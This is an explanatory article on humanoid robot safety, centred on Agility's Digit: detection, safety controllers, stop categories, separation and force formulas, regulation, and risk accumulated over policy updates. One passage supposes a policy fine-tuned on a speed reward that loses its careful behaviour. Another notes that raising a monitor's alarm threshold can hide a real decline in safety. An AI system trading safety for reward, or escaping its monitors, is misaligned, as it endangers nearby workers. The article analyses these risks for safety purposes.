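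*New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the robot's launch press release, which states that AI algorithms and several kinds of sensor continuously monitor for people. When they detect someone, the robot moves out of the way, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The robot also warns people with lights and sounds before it moves.

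Sitting makes sense for a 129-kilogram robot because it no longer has to balance and a fall would release less energy. A fall can release about 1,140 joules if the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, compared with about 510 joules at 0.4 metres.

All of this depends on the robot detecting the person. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says the robot first has to tell a human from a stone pillar. None of the launch coverage gives a miss rate or a detection distance. Small error rates add up. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. If a robot met people 200 times a day and missed one in 10,000, it would miss someone about every 50 days, and a fleet of 500 would miss about ten people a day.

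### Which parts are independent of the policy

The third generation of Agility Robotics' Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but it reports that Digit would fall if it lost contact with that controller. The current design has a safety PLC inside the robot, a dedicated industrial computer that intervenes if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives the PLC's rating as performance level d, which on the scale engineers use for safety controls means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

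Digit 5 also has an independent safety controller. According to 智东西, it starts graded protective measures when a person enters a danger zone. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls the mechanism "software-based", which is compatible with 智东西's description because a separate controller also runs software.

A safety system that is independent of the policy can still include learned components. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes Digit's whole-body controller as a learned model that Agility developed in simulation. The robot's human detection also uses AI and runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer. NVIDIA describes a "safety island" on this computer that is physically separate from the main processors and has its own power, clocks and connections. This separation can keep safety logic running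 when the main software crashes, but the logic can't respond to a worker crouching behind a pallet if the detector misses them.

As a partial remedy, NVIDIA's design for external warehouse cameras includes a monitor that checks whether the images have become unlike the training data, for instance because the lights have dimmed. If they have, the system falls back to a safe state. The same design can also switch off a forklift's onboard safety functions while the cameras show that the area is clear, so a camera error could remove protection. Digit's own detection relies on onboard sensors. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Agility announced a partnership with FORT Robotics to add a stop pendant for a human supervisor and sensing beyond the robot's own.

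Digit does not yet have outside approval. NVIDIA says its inspection lab examines the robot's safety software and AI components before a third party decides on final certification.

### Protective stops, separation and force limits

A protective stop halts the robot when a safety function detects danger. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts it, and a category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on. Category 0 is often acceptable for a robot arm with brakes, but it would make a standing humanoid collapse, so Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit uses category 1. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over.

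Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people that it can stop before they meet. A simplified form of the required distance is

S = v_h (t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + d_b + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time, t_b the braking time, d_b the braking distance and C an allowance for measurement error. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.2 seconds, the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and C is 0.1 metres. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second needs a separation of 0.98 metres. At 1 metre per second it needs 1.67 metres, mostly because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes.

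Force limiting allows contact but keeps it below a threshold for pain or injury. In a simple model of a collision, the energy of the impact compresses the body like a spring, which gives a maximum speed of

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Here F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the combined effective mass, given by 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot. Suppose the limit is 200 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the effective masses are 40 kilograms for the person and 10 for the moving arm. Then μ is 8 kilograms, and the arm may move at up to 0.45 metres per second. If the arm picks up a 10-kilogram load, μ rises to 13.3 kilograms, and the same speed produces a force of about 260 newtons.

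### What survives a fine-tune

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a policy on a reward for speed, and the robot starts to reach past people twice as fast as before. If the separation monitor calculates the protective separation distance S from the measured speed, it still stops the robot in time, but at a greater distance from the person. The loss of careful behaviour then shows up as extra stops and lower productivity, whereas a constraint held in the weights could be lost without any such signal.

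The protection is weaker if an engineer fixed the distance in advance. A zone of 0.98 metres, set for a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, is 0.69 metres too short at 1 metre per second. A separate speed limit in the safety controller would solve this problem, because the controller would stop the robot for exceeding the limit even with nobody near.

Unlike a fixed machine, a humanoid also has to keep its balance while it stops under power or sits down. *Built for the Real World* does not specify which controller does this. If the safety PLC only sends a request to sit and the learned whole-body controller carries it out, the response depends on weights that fine-tuning can change, so the robot could topple even if the PLC sends the right signal at the right time. A developer would then have to retest sitting and stopping with every new policy version, from the awkward postures the new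 task requires and with the task's heaviest load.

The tools can change too. Digit 5 accepts a paddle, pincer, claw or five-fingered hand. Claims Journal gives its maximum load as 50 pounds, up from about 35. A long tool extends the danger zone, and a large box may block a sensor's view of the person in front of it.

Other hazards fall outside these functions. A robot carrying a hot pan may keep the correct distance, speed and force and still drop it, splashing oil on someone two metres away. Stopping the robot can make matters worse if its grip depends on power, or if it squats suddenly and tips the pan. The safety controller would need information about what the robot is holding, which distance sensors don't provide. A robot may also move safely throughout a task but leave a heavy box half over the edge of a shelf, and the box may fall an hour later. In such cases, the main protection is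 the policy's own training or a rule against carrying the object, and fine-tuning can weaken the protection that training provides.

### Does a new policy version trigger reassessment?

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot itself in Part 1 and the complete application, including the tool, workpiece and surroundings, in Part 2. It incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, including separation monitoring and force limits. Under this approach, safety is a property of the application, so an arm that is acceptable with a soft gripper may be unacceptable with a knife. The risk assessment therefore needs review if fine-tuning changes the paths, speeds, loads or tasks it assumed, but not merely because the policy has a new version number.

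The standard was written for machines that stay upright when they lose power. A working group is preparing ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to balance. Agility Robotics, which takes part in the group, wrote shortly before the launch of Digit 5 that the group was still developing the standard and a US technical report on the same subject. In October, Koetsier (2026) judged in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that standards for humanoids without fences were far from ready. Agility may therefore begin deliveries before there is a finished standard for assessing falls.

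In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the older Machinery Directive in January 2027. ISO standards are voluntary, but the regulation is law. As adopted in 2023, it defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change, made after the machine is on the market or in service, that meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
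- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. Fine-tuning is a digital change, but the other conditions in the definition exclude many cases. If Agility ships an update that it planned for in its original risk assessment, the update is not a substantial modification. If a customer trains the robot to carry hot oil and this requires a new interlocked guard, it probably is. If a customer's fine-tune makes the robot faster but the existing separation monitor is still adequate, the change is not a substantial modification, even though earlier measurements of the policy's collisions no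 longer apply.

This test is hard to apply to the hot pan example. A fine-tuned policy that drops things more often increases a risk, but the natural remedy may be more training, which is neither a guard nor a stability measure. In that case, the change arguably falls outside the definition. The regulation's general duties still apply to the manufacturer, whose risk assessment must cover how a machine designed to change its behaviour could foreseeably evolve. Such a machine must also not act beyond its defined task and movement space.

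The regulation separately requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in. This requirement does not cover a policy that only performs the task if something else provides the safety functions, so manufacturers have a practical reason to keep the two separate. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a person detector that uses machine learning to provide a safety function. If the detector's weights stay frozen after training, a manufacturer could argue that it does not evolve, and the regulation's definitions do not settle the matter.

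It also requires that a log of the safety software versions uploaded to a machine be kept for five years. A learned policy might not count as safety software, so a manufacturer would be wise to log policy versions too.

### Which evidence to renew after an update

In their October 2026 survey, Zhou and colleagues distinguish accepting an update, which makes it the starting point for later training, from releasing it, which allows the robot to operate physically under stated conditions. An update may be good enough for further training but still unfit for release. Being safer than an unsafe predecessor does not by itself make a new version fit for release.

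Their survey pairs types of change with the checks needed before a developer reuses old safety evidence. The table condenses it.

| Change | Older evidence | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned policy | Measured safety costs | Costs in old and new conditions, and during the adaptation itself |
| New setting | Bounds that assume the settings are alike | Whether the evidence covers the new setting, and whether states and actions still correspond |
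| New dynamics or interface | Proof that a filter keeps the robot in a safe region | Sensing, motor limits, timing and the state at handover |
| New monitor or recovery controller | Rates of false alarms, estimates of recovery | Missed hazards, delays and whether recovery is still possible |
| Repeated choice among versions | Statistical confidence from tests | Error control across all rounds |

These checks interact, so Zhou and colleagues want developers to assess the policy, monitor, action interface and backup controller together. A policy update can make an unchanged monitor unreliable, for instance by changing the internal features that the monitor reads. The monitor may then trigger more alarms, and raising the alarm threshold to reduce them can hide a real decline in safety. Going back to the old policy doesn't always solve the problem, because the cause may be a worn joint or a change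 in the floor's friction.

The last row concerns using the same test results to choose a policy and to judge its safety. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a policy in the same 100 scenarios and releases one that has no violations. If every version has a true violation rate of 3%, each has about a 5% chance of showing no violations. The chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is about 62%, if their results are independent. Before releasing the chosen version, the developer needs to test it in new scenarios or statistically correct its results for the selection.

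### Twenty updates at one per cent each

Even when every update passes its checks, the risk accumulates. Let V_k be the event that the robot violates a safety constraint in round k, and let δ_k be an upper bound on its probability. Zhou and colleagues give the total over K rounds as

Pr(V₁ or V₂ or … or V_K) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

If each of 20 updates has at most a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is at most 20%, whether or not the updates are independent. If they are independent and each has exactly a 1% chance, the total chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. It reaches 20% only if no two updates can both have a violation. To keep the total bound to at most 1%, a company would need a bound of 0.05% per update.

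The 20% bound holds only if each of the 20 per-round bounds is valid for the robot as it is in that round. Suppose a developer estimates a risk of 1% per round at the start, then fits a heavier gripper after round 10 without re-estimating the risk. If the true risk is now 3% per round, the correct sum is 10 × 1% + 10 × 3% = 40%, not the recorded 20%. Each bound must also cover the rejected trials, resets and recoveries in its round.

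Such bounds are hard to establish by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a round carries at most a 1% risk, a developer would have to repeat the whole round 299 times without a violation. To have 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together, the developer would have to repeat each round 597 times without a violation, using a simple correction for multiple bounds.

A safety function outside the policy is a better starting point because its failure rate does not have to be estimated again whenever the policy's weights change. The earlier Digit's safety PLC is rated at performance level d, which means the chance of a dangerous failure over 1,000 hours is below 0.1%. Over 20 rounds of 1,000 hours each, the chance is below 2%, provided the hardware stays within its rated conditions and service life. This bound covers only failures of the safety function. A violation can also occur while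 the function works correctly, for example when the detector misses a worker, the humanoid loses its balance while sitting down, or a robot drops a pan.
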